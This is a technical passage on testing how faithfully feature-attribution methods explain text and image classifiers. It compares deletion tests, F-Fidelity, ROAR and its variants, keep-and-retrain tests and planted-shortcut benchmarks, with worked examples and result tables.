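Retraining a model on texts from which an attribution method has deleted words creates another problem. Suppose the method tends to pick words near the start of negative reviews and near the end of positive ones. The retrained model can then learn the label from the position of the gaps, without reading any words. Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to prevent this leakage. It works as follows:

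1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs from which up to a fraction β of the elements are missing at random.
2. Take the s highest-ranked elements of a test input, and delete a random sample of them instead of all of them.
3. Limit the sample to βn elements, where n is the size of the input, so that the test never deletes more than the fine-tuning did.
4. Repeat over the test set and record the fall in accuracy.

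A second score does the same with the elements outside the top s, and there a small fall in the output is good. In a 200-token review with β = 0.1, for example, the evaluator can delete at most 20 tokens, even if half of the top 50 would be 25. The fine-tuning never uses an explanation, so the copy cannot learn to associate the gaps left by an attribution method's deletions with a label. The same copy also works for every method, whereas ROAR has to retrain for each.

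To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and added increasing amounts of noise, up to 100%. A good measure should rank the noisier versions lower. They scored each measure from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct order. On small photographs explained with Grad-CAM, an image method, plain deletion scored −0.81, ROAR scored −0.99 and F-Fidelity scored 0.60. All three scored 1 when they deleted the least important parts of the image first.

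On text, however, F-Fidelity did no better overall than plain deletion. Zheng and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain recurrent networks on SST-2 and BoolQ, and plain deletion ranked the degraded explanations in almost exactly the right order. They conclude that text models are often robust to missing words and recommend simpler deletion tests for models that are. To identify those models, they suggest first measuring accuracy at several masking rates.

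This is some evidence that strange inputs are a smaller problem for text than for images, but the test was easy. All the versions of an explanation lose the same number of tokens under the same replacement rule, so strangeness affects them in similar ways. Comparing two different attribution methods is harder, because one may happen to select words whose removal makes the input stranger. The known order also assumes that integrated gradients is more faithful than noise for these models. The gain of up to 22.9 points on SNLI shows that some text models perform poorly when tokens are missing.

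### Counting only changes the model trained for

The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the developer Guide Labs, requires familiar inputs. The scores must predict the effect of a change within a set tolerance (agreement), and the change must be of a kind that the model saw in training or was explicitly trained to handle (validity).

One view is that a deletion test is valid only if the classifier has learned to handle gaps. Otherwise, the test doesn't measure faithfulness at all, even noisily. This view avoids the question of how much of a fall in output comes from lost evidence and how much from the strangeness of the input, but people can still disagree about what counts as preparation. For example, BERT was trained on texts with 15% of their tokens masked, which may not prepare it for texts with 80% masked.

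Tests of faithfulness can disagree even when the changes they make to the input are valid. Suppose the OR model has learned to handle every kind of gap. Leave-one-out correctly predicts that masking either "superb" or "excellent" alone will change nothing. Adding the two scores predicts that masking both will also change nothing, but the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The scores are therefore faithful for single masks but not for pairs.

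Guide Labs used masking in the first phase of training instead of in fine-tuning. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens at masking rates between 0% and 100%, so masked tokens are part of its normal input. On average, it scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison is weak evidence of how much masking alone lowers scores, because Steerling-8B also has a component that routes its predictions through human-readable concepts.

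### Explaining a different model

All of these training methods change the model, and they may also change which tokens it relies on. Suppose a classifier uses only the rating "3 out of 10" and ignores the rest of the review. Counterfactual Training deletes at least half the tokens from the extra copies, so the rating will often be incomplete or missing. To classify those copies, the model has to learn that "wooden" and "dull" also indicate a negative review. It may then use these words in intact reviews too, which would enlarge its reference set but hardly change its accuracy.

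On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls when the top-ranked tokens are deleted, was 52.0 for the ordinary models and 36.3 for those with Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues take such drops as evidence that strange inputs had inflated the original scores. But the new models may also have learned to use more of the redundant evidence in each text, so that deleting the top tokens lowers the output less. Both effects reduce comprehensiveness, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

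Hase and colleagues would use the model with the extra training, and they think it is a mistake to prefer an ordinary model because its scores make it look easier to explain. Madsen and colleagues likewise insist that people should evaluate the same model they deploy. A developer who has not yet released a classifier can easily follow this advice. The explanation then describes the deployed model, even if the extra training changes which words that model relies on.

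An auditor explaining a decision that a lender's model made last year does not have this option. F-Fidelity leaves the original model in place but measures the behaviour of a fine-tuned copy. Hase and colleagues object to an earlier proposal for a separate evaluation model because its scores may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task. This objection also applies to F-Fidelity, although a copy that starts from the original model's weights is probably closer to that model than one trained from scratch.

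The copy could still help the auditor decide how much to trust a deletion test on the original. If both models are about equally accurate on texts with the same random gaps, unfamiliarity probably explains little of the fall in the original's output. If the copy is much more accurate, the remaining words contain evidence that the original fails to use when there are gaps, so the original's deletion scores are suspect.

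## What does retraining without the top-ranked tokens measure?

A retraining test removes the top-ranked features from every example in a dataset, trains a new model on what is left and records the new model's accuracy. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so gaps in a test input are no longer unusual. If accuracy falls, the removed features carried information about the label that the rest of the input could not replace. This doesn't prove that the original model relied on those features, and most objections to the test are based on this limitation.

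### Remove and retrain

The standard version, ROAR, comes from image classification. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe these steps:

1. Train a classifier, then use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
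3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Do the same with a random ranking and compare.

An attribution method does well if removing its top pixels lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels does.

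A network called ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of intact images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on, rather than from missing information.

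On all three photograph collections in the study, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or a third gradient method lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from several noisy copies of the image, did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, which average the squared scores or take their variance, did far better than random, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

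They also warn that a poor result can arise either because the removed features did not matter to the model or because other features carried the same information.

### Recomputing the ranking after each round

Such redundancy is common in text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a ranking might put "great" and "movie" first. After both are masked, "liked" still indicates the sentiment, so a retrained model loses no accuracy, and ROAR's result doesn't show whether the ranking was wrong.

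Madsen and colleagues designed Recursive ROAR to deal with this in their 2021 study of attribution for text. In each round, they mask the top 10% of tokens, train a new model, and use that model to recompute the ranking. Their later test of models trained with masking follows the same steps but without the retraining. Once "great" is gone, the new model has to use "liked", so a faithful method should now put "liked" near the top.

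They checked the idea on a synthetic task that Hooker and colleagues had invented. Each example is a list of 16 numbers,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label is 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, while z, η and the 16 entries of ε are random and change with every example. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only the first four features contain any trace of z. They all contain the same z, which makes them mutually redundant. The ideal ranking puts these four first, in any order.

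Suppose a linear model gives its largest weights to features 1, 2 and 3, the next largest to feature 9, and a small one to feature 4. Plain ROAR removes features 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the retrained model can still recover z from feature 4. Recursive ROAR trains a new model after removing the first three. That model can recover z only from feature 4, so it gives feature 4 a large weight, and Recursive ROAR removes it next. When Madsen and colleagues ranked features by a linear model's weights, Recursive ROAR produced the same curve as the ideal order, and plain ROAR did worse.

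The number of tokens masked at each step also matters. On the synthetic dataset bAbI-3, masking the top 10% of tokens in one step (about 30 tokens, ranked by gradient size) left RoBERTa with a score of about 65%. Masking only ten tokens, but recomputing the ranking after each one, lowered the score to about 30%. Continuing one token at a time was impractical for Madsen and colleagues, so their main results use steps of 10% and probably leave some redundancy.

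### One score per method, and how much it varies

Madsen and colleagues summarise each experiment with RACU, the relative area between curves. Let p_i be the model's performance after ranked masking of a share r_i of the tokens, b_i its performance after random masking of the same share, and b_I its performance with everything masked. Then

RACU = Σ ½(r_{i+1} − r_i)[(b_i − p_i) + (b_{i+1} − p_{i+1})] / Σ ½(r_{i+1} − r_i)[(b_i − b_I) + (b_{i+1} − b_I)]

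RACU divides the area between the random curve and the method's curve by what that area would be if the method's performance dropped immediately to its fully masked level. For example, suppose accuracy is 90% with no tokens masked and 50% with all of them masked. With half masked, it is 80% under random masking and 65% under ranked masking. The areas are 7.5 and 25, so RACU is 30%. A negative score means that random masking did more damage than ranked masking. Madsen and colleagues later used the same score for their models trained with masking.

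Madsen and colleagues tested attention, gradient size, gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, with five random seeds each. They used RoBERTa and a BiLSTM with attention, like the one in Jain and Wallace's experiments. They tested attention only on the BiLSTM because a transformer has many sets of attention weights and no agreed way to combine them. The table gives RACU as a percentage for three of the methods. The diabetes task uses hospital records.

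| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention | BiLSTM, gradient size | BiLSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient size | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "both model-dependent and task-dependent", meaning that the best method changes with the architecture and with the dataset. On SNLI, integrated gradients had the highest score of any method for RoBERTa and the lowest for the BiLSTM. For RoBERTa, it came first on IMDB and SNLI but last on all three bAbI tasks. A developer therefore can't choose a method just because it did well on another model or dataset.

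These reversals are better evidence than the individual numbers. The −27.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −77.0 to −9.9, and RoBERTa's accuracy on intact bAbI-3 texts varied widely between seeds. On SNLI, Madsen and colleagues masked only one of the two sentences. RoBERTa scored 71% with the other sentence alone and 91% with both, so the 56.7% describes performance within a fairly narrow range.

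### What the data offers and what the model uses

Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR relies on an unstated assumption that is too strong. The assumption is that once the model's most important features are removed, the remaining ones contain almost no information about the label. But the original model may have ignored many useful features, and a retrained model can learn to use them. The attribution method is meant to describe the original model, yet it scores worse under ROAR because of information that only the retrained model uses.

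On a synthetic task, Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 features without z first. Deleting those features quickly reduced accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

The formula suggests another reading. Every feature contains a multiple of η that is typically about ten times as strong as the trace of z. A linear model has to cancel η to recover z, and the least-squares solution generally uses the other 12 features to help. Deleting them disrupts the cancellation, so the deletion test correctly showed that the original model relied on them. A retrained model can cancel η with the first four features alone, so it performs almost as well without the rest, and ROAR correctly showed that they add little information about z.

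Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model is a different model, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original one. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, is more cautious and treats ROAR as an indicator of the dataset's key features. Madsen and colleagues say that their test evaluates an architecture, and that the spread across seeds shows what to expect from a single trained model. Such a test is useful to a developer choosing an attribution method before training, but much less useful to an auditor, whose one model may be an exception.

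Zhou and colleagues describe how retraining can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and the original model uses only "superb". A correct ranking puts "superb" first. If that word is removed, a new model learns to use "excellent" and is just as accurate, so the ranking gets no credit under ROAR.

Recursive ROAR fixes this case because it removes "excellent" in the second round, and accuracy then falls. But a ranking that is wrong about the original model and starts with "excellent" can get the same score. The second model then has to use "superb", and if the method now finds "superb", accuracy also falls in the second round. Recursion therefore keeps correct rankings from being rejected but doesn't detect this kind of error.

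### Rules that ignore the model

If retraining measures where the information is, a rule that finds the information without using the model should do well. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) provides an example with a model that classifies lung nodules in CT scans as malignant or benign. The model divides each image into 64 patches, and a learned gate determines which patches can influence the prediction. Parveen and Zia removed 16 patches per image, retrained a separate classifier without a gate and recorded its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one.

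They compared the gate with hidden attention, a method that derives attention-like weights from the model's internal computation, and with simply removing the 16 patches in the centre. They then repeated the experiment with every image shifted by 24 pixels:

| Patches removed | AUROC, centred images | AUROC, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Random | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Highest-ranked by the gate | 0.721 | 0.666 |
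| Highest-ranked by hidden attention | 0.702 | 0.643 |
| Centre | 0.647 | 0.886 |

On the centred images, the rule that ignores the model got the best result because removing the patches it chose harmed the classifier most. These images were cropped around the nodule, so removing the centre removes most of the nodule. After the shift, the central patches contained only 10% of the nodule, compared with 69% for the gate's patches, and removing the central patches improved the classifier. Parveen and Zia suspect that the removal left the classifier with less irrelevant detail to overfit.

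The experiment used one seed and one level of removal, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the reversal is too large to depend on them. It shows that a random ranking is easy to beat, because a rule can do so using information about how the images were prepared. In sentiment classification, a fixed list of emotive words would probably also beat a random ranking, whichever words the classifier used.

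Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, make a more general argument from information theory. They use the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that changing an attribution map without using the model cannot add information about the model. If such a change improves the ROAR score, the improvement can't come from new information about the model.

ROAR can rate scores that contain no information about the model above scores that identify exactly which feature is important to it. In a small example that proves this, each input has two features, both coin flips, and the label equals the first. The informative scores put the first feature on top for a random half of the inputs and the second for the other half, matching the feature that is important to the model in each case. Removing the top feature leaves the label visible in half of the inputs, so the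 best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. Fixed scores that always put the first feature on top contain no information about the model, but removing that feature lowers retrained accuracy to 50%, so ROAR rates them higher.

Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps for three image datasets. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second smoothing method did so in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect from smoothing its own method's maps.

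The blurring results alone are less damaging than they look, because altering a ranking can bring it closer to the truth without adding information. For example, if a method ranks all the tokens in exactly the wrong order, reversing the list makes it perfect. Blurring might likewise average out noise and make the map more faithful.

That defence does not work for Song and colleagues' comparison of two random rules. On a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one randomly placed rectangle of the same area. Neither rule uses any information about the model, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the removed area. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't do this when the rectangle covers the bird.

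Song and colleagues did not run experiments on text. There, a method that highlights whole phrases might gain a similar advantage over one that highlights scattered words, because readers and language models can often fill in a single missing word from context.

### When removal reveals the label

Removing tokens can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to prevent this leak. Madsen and colleagues describe another leak, through the tokens that remain.

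Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and the word "and" appears in 60 of the positive ones and 40 of the negative ones. A classifier that uses only this word is right 60% of the time. An attribution method ranks "and" high in the positive reviews, because it supports the positive label, and low in the negative ones, so the test deletes it only from the positive reviews. Now every review that contains "and" is negative. A new classifier that predicts "negative" for reviews containing "and" and "positive" for the rest is right about all 100 positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Deleting the word has raised accuracy from 60% to 70%.

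Deleting a word from one class does not always make it more useful for predicting the label. If "awful" appears in 80 of 100 negative reviews and 20 of 100 positive ones, deleting it from the negative reviews reduces the accuracy of the best one-word classifier from 80% to 60%. When the two classes are equally common, deleting a word from the class where it appears more often makes that word more useful on its own only if it was less than twice as common there as in the other class. Words weakly connected to the label are therefore the main problem, and a long text contains many of them.

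The leak arises because researchers explain the correct label rather than the one the model predicted. Madsen and colleagues defend this choice because removing the tokens behind a model's mistake could help the next model, and a method's score would then depend on the classifier's accuracy. Using the predicted label would not reduce the leak much, since a good classifier's predictions nearly always match the correct labels.

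Recursive ROAR partly protects against leakage. Once "and" has become a sign of a negative review, a faithful method should rank it highly in negative reviews and remove it in the next round. On bAbI-3, however, RoBERTa's performance still rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked, so leakage may partly explain the negative score for integrated gradients on that dataset. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. It can still put two methods in the wrong order if one leaks more than the other.

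### The sign problem

Cai and colleagues examine the same kind of leak in tasks with many classes and trace it to negative scores. ROAR removes tokens from the highest score down, so it removes tokens with strongly negative scores last. But these tokens are important evidence for another class.

Suppose a classifier sorts news articles by topic, with 100 articles on each, and the word "shares" appears in 60 business articles and 30 technology articles. In the business articles, the word gets a high score and is removed. In the technology articles, it counts as evidence for business, so it gets a negative score and stays. Only a third of the articles containing "shares" were about technology before the removal, but all of them are afterwards, so a retrained model can use the word to identify technology articles with certainty. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a feature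 shared in this way always becomes more informative about the class in which it survives.

A token can even get a negative score while raising the logit of the correct class. Suppose the correct class is technology, and the logits for technology and business are 2 and 0 without the token and 3 and 2 with it. The token lowers the softmax probability of technology from 0.88 to 0.73 because it raises the business logit more than the technology logit. A method that explains the probability should therefore give the token a negative score, and ROAR will leave it in the text.

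The simplest remedy is to ignore the sign and remove tokens in order of absolute score. Hooker and colleagues' original results offer some evidence that this helps. When they squared the scores before ranking, which gives the same ranking as dropping the sign, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation went from worse than random to slightly better. The sign problem therefore explains part of these methods' poor results under ROAR, but not all of it, because squaring the scores and then averaging over noisy copies of the input helped far more.

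### Keeping instead of removing

Ignoring the sign doesn't solve the problem of redundant tokens, so Cai and colleagues also reverse the test. Keep and retrain (KEAR) keeps the top-ranked features, removes the rest and trains a new model. A ranking method does well if the new model is accurate, so it has to find useful features but not every useful feature in the data.

KAFT (keep and fine-tune) makes the new model more like the original by starting from the original's weights and training briefly on a sample of the altered data. KAFT-C freezes everything except the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each class. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than KEAR. Freezing most of the network also weakens the objection that retraining tests a different model.

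For their main comparison, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the final layer separately on images with only the top-ranked pixels and on images without the pixels that had the largest absolute scores. They then measured the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better. They used two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and SwinT (a transformer).

| Attribution method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
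|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients did well on ResNet50 but barely beat a random ranking on SwinT. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the weak SwinT result. The slope may be almost flat along most of the path from the blank image to the real one, so averaging over the path adds little, or the effects of different features may cancel. For example, with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two inputs equal. The slope along the path is therefore zero and both features score zero, although changing either one would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path avoids exact cancellation, which fits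 the strong result for the smoothed version. Cai and colleagues did not test either cause separately.

An earlier result counts against KEAR. Hooker and colleagues ran the same test, which they called keep and retrain, and found that all the methods got similar results. They concluded that it is easier to find pixels worth keeping than pixels whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

Keeping tokens can also leak the label. If "and" is kept in the 200 reviews only where it ranks highly, in the 60 positive reviews, it becomes a perfect sign of a positive review, and a classifier that uses it alone is right 80% of the time, up from 60%. This leakage is more dangerous than leakage in a removal test, where it makes a method look worse. When high accuracy counts in a method's favor, leakage makes the method look better, even if the original model barely used the word. Freezing most of the network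 may limit this effect, but the final layer can still learn from the leak.

### Is agreement with theory a fair test of a test?

Cai and colleagues support their tests partly by comparing the results with what they expected. They expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it compares the input with an explicit baseline, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients because it reduces noise. Under ROAR, all three methods scored below random on three small image datasets, and integrated gradients ranked anywhere from first to last among them. Under KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C, integrated gradients consistently ranked first. They take this as a sign that ROAR is distorted and that the new tests work.

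This reasoning is circular if nothing else supports it. An evaluation should test whether a method with attractive theoretical properties is faithful in practice, and it cannot do that if we use those same properties to decide which evaluation to trust. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It reports that integrated gradients satisfies its axioms but does poorly on ROAR, and takes this as evidence that benchmarks are necessary.

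The theory also predicts less than Cai and colleagues want from it, because the guarantee that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b) does not imply that the largest scores belong to the features the model relied on. A simpler reason for integrated gradients to do well is that, in these experiments, its baseline is also the value that replaces the removed pixels. Pham and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in text.

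The argument is not entirely circular, however. The sign problem follows from how ROAR removes features, and anyone can check the arithmetic without assuming anything about integrated gradients. The improvement from squaring the scores also doesn't depend on the expected order. These are good reasons to distrust ROAR, but they don't show that KAFT-C is right, since the two tests could both be wrong. The SwinT result is more encouraging, because Cai and colleagues accepted a result that contradicted their theory, which a test that can only confirm expectations would not have produced. But they had no independent way to tell whether integrated gradients or the test had failed on SwinT.

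### Who can run the test

Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs. The pruning study compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, for 120 runs. Even that many runs would have taken too much compute on ImageNet, so the study used a dataset of much smaller images.

Text classifiers usually take less computation to fine-tune, but Recursive ROAR also needs new attributions for the whole dataset in every round, and the rounds must run one after another. Integrated gradients took about two thirds of the computing time in Madsen and colleagues' study. Leave-one-out would take far longer, since their IMDB training set has 17,212 reviews averaging 181 tokens, and a single round would require about 3.1 million runs of the model. They consider Shapley values infeasible and expect difficulties with large language models,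 which are hard to fine-tune repeatedly. By 2023, Madsen and colleagues had replaced retraining with models that learn to handle masks from the start, citing the computation required, the leaked labels and the change of model.

For many users, the main obstacle to running ROAR is access rather than computing power. A company that sends its texts to another firm's classifier over the internet usually has neither the weights nor the training data, so it can't run ROAR. KAFT-C needs less computing power, but it still requires access to the model's last layer and a set of labelled examples. A deletion test needs only the model's outputs.

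Even with full access, ROAR produces one accuracy figure for a whole dataset. It can help a lender choose between two attribution methods, but it doesn't show whether the ranking for a particular rejected application is correct.

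## Can a known answer be planted and similarity measured directly?

Researchers can compare a ranking with the reference set directly if they train the model themselves to rely on tokens they have chosen. They plant a cue that determines the label in the training data, check that the trained model uses it, and count how many of the cue's tokens each attribution method ranks at the top. Sarpong and Commey value this approach because, unlike human rationales, it provides a known answer about what the model relied on. But the answer covers only the planted cue, and a method that finds an artificial cue may still miss natural ones.

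### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues proposed a protocol with six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that an attribution method should be able to find, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Take a real dataset and add copies of some of its texts, with the shortcut tokens inserted and the labels set by the shortcut. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
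3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. The two should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the first model relies on the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of the synthetic test texts with each attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the shortcut tokens, using precision and covering depth.

The main shortcut tokens, #0 and #1, never occur in the original texts. Bastings and colleagues used them in three ways:

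- **Single token:** #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate natural cues that span several words, such as "3 out of 10". For these, Bastings and colleagues also put a single special token into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so the model could not treat every text with a special token as synthetic.

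They applied each shortcut to three datasets: short film reviews from SST-2, longer ones from IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The BERT models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on all nine synthetic test sets, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%. Since the label of a synthetic text does not depend on its original words, only a model that uses the planted tokens can score above 50%. Learning the shortcut reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

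This check is convincing for single tokens but less so for the token in context. Every synthetic test text contains the context token, so a model that ignored it and used only #0 or #1 would also score 100%. Its reference set would then contain only one token instead of two. The lone tokens in the ordinary training texts discourage this, and the results suggest that BERT did use both. On SST-2, one attribution method ranked both tokens in the top two for nearly every text, which would be unlikely if the model had ignored one of them.

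### Which methods found the planted tokens

The table gives precision for BERT, where 1 means that the planted tokens always filled the top places.

| Method and configuration | SST-2, single token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, token in context | Toxicity, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector's entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
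| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The simplest method, the length of the gradient vector, did best. Some researchers had dismissed it because its scores are never negative. Taking the mean of the vector's entries instead keeps the sign but lets positive and negative entries cancel, and precision fell by more than half. An earlier attempt to find single planted tokens in SST-2 using this mean found only 12% to 13% of them, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the configuration.

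Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of zero vectors, it had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, although it takes at least 100 steps and gradient times input takes one. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of each text to do well. It also did better when removed words were replaced with the symbol for unknown words than with the mask symbol, scoring 0.88 rather than 0.62 on SST-2 with the token in context. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because unknown words occur during fine-tuning but the mask symbol never does.

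The methods ranked quite differently on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Gradient times input had a precision of 1 for single-token shortcuts on all three datasets. On SST-2, the precision of gradient length fell from 0.95 for single-token shortcuts to about 0.5 for both two-token shortcuts. A precision of 0.5 usually means that only one of the two tokens was in the top two. For the ordered pair in toxic comments, two gradient-based methods had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but a developer would have had to read 13 tokens on average to find both tokens of the pair with the first method and 21 with the second.

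Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in these figures could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.99 and 0.29.

### Making the cue necessary

A model might ignore a planted cue if the rest of the input already predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues prevent this with label reassignment. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then insert a cue that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores the cue can at best know the original label, which matches the new one with probability r. If r is below one half, it does better by always giving the opposite answer. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

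p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.8 the limit is 80%, and with r = 0.5 it is 50%. Any model with a higher expected accuracy must use the cue. On a small test set a model could pass the limit by luck, and Zhou and colleagues bound the chance of getting at least a share p of N examples right:

Σ_{n=⌊pN⌋}^{N} C(N, n) · (p*)ⁿ · (1 − p*)^{N−n}

With r = 0.5, a model that ignores the cue gets at least nine out of ten texts right about 1% of the time. Its chance of getting 970 out of 1,000 right is practically zero.

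The first experiment used photographs of pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random and an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, added to every image in one class. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, almost all of the attribution should fall in the region where the artefact can appear, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best. On average it placed 69% of its attribution in a region covering 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

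When r is above one half, the original features are still informative and the model may use them too, so the cue should no longer get all the credit. Zhou and colleagues calculated the minimum share it should get, measuring credit as a Shapley value for accuracy. For example, a perfect classifier with r = 0.8 has an accuracy of 50% with no information, 100% with the cue, and at most 80% with only the original features. The cue therefore adds 50 points on its own and at least 20 points when the original features are already available. The average is at least 35 points, or 70% of the total rise of 50. In general, the cue's share should be at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as predicted, but its attribution to the other artefacts did not.

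### Attention and rationales in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A BiLSTM with attention classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly. Because the labels were random, it could only do this by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but got only 8.6% of the attention. Their mean share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

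In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. In the other half, the articles all became "a" or all became "the" at random. When the first half was informative, its articles got 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 points. One model attended only to informative articles, while others trained on the same data did not. When the second half was informative, its articles got 12.0% and the uninformative ones got about 12.6%.

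The weights are probably low because the BiLSTM mixes information between positions, so the vector for "beer" in "the beer" can encode that "the" came before it. Zhou and colleagues consider the dispute over attention settled for these datasets but leave it open for natural ones.

Rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those, did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested one version trained by reinforcement learning and another trained with a smooth approximation of the selection step. They trained both to select between 7% and 15% of the words. When all articles were informative, precision and recall were close to the best possible for every model except one, which mostly selected the first few words of each review, along with some articles.

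The best possible precision or recall is often well below 1 here. If 7.9% of the words are articles, a model that selects 15% of the words cannot have a precision above 0.53, and one that selects 7% cannot have a recall above 0.89.

When half the articles were uninformative, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles. But the version trained by reinforcement learning often selected uninformative articles and left out informative ones. A rationale model's design guarantees that the classifier receives only the selected words, but it does not show which of those words mattered.

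### When the planted cue is the wrong reference

A model can learn a planted cue without relying on it alone. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) gave dogs and birds different backgrounds, found that a network could classify the images from the backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. So accuracy on the background alone doesn't show that a network ignores the animal when both are present.

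Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim, in which a network classifies backgrounds and an added object is correlated with the label. Yang and Kim expect the object to get credit, but the network could rely entirely on the background. Cutting objects out to test for this creates another problem, because a dog-shaped hole reveals that the object was a dog.

The model can also rely on the absence of a cue. If researchers insert #1 into positive reviews and nothing into negative ones, the model may call a review negative because #1 is missing. A token ranking can list only the words in that review, so no ranking of it could be correct. In an image, by contrast, a method can highlight the place where a watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area in which any class's cue could appear, and criticise earlier benchmarks for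 counting only the area of the cue that is present. They found that the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

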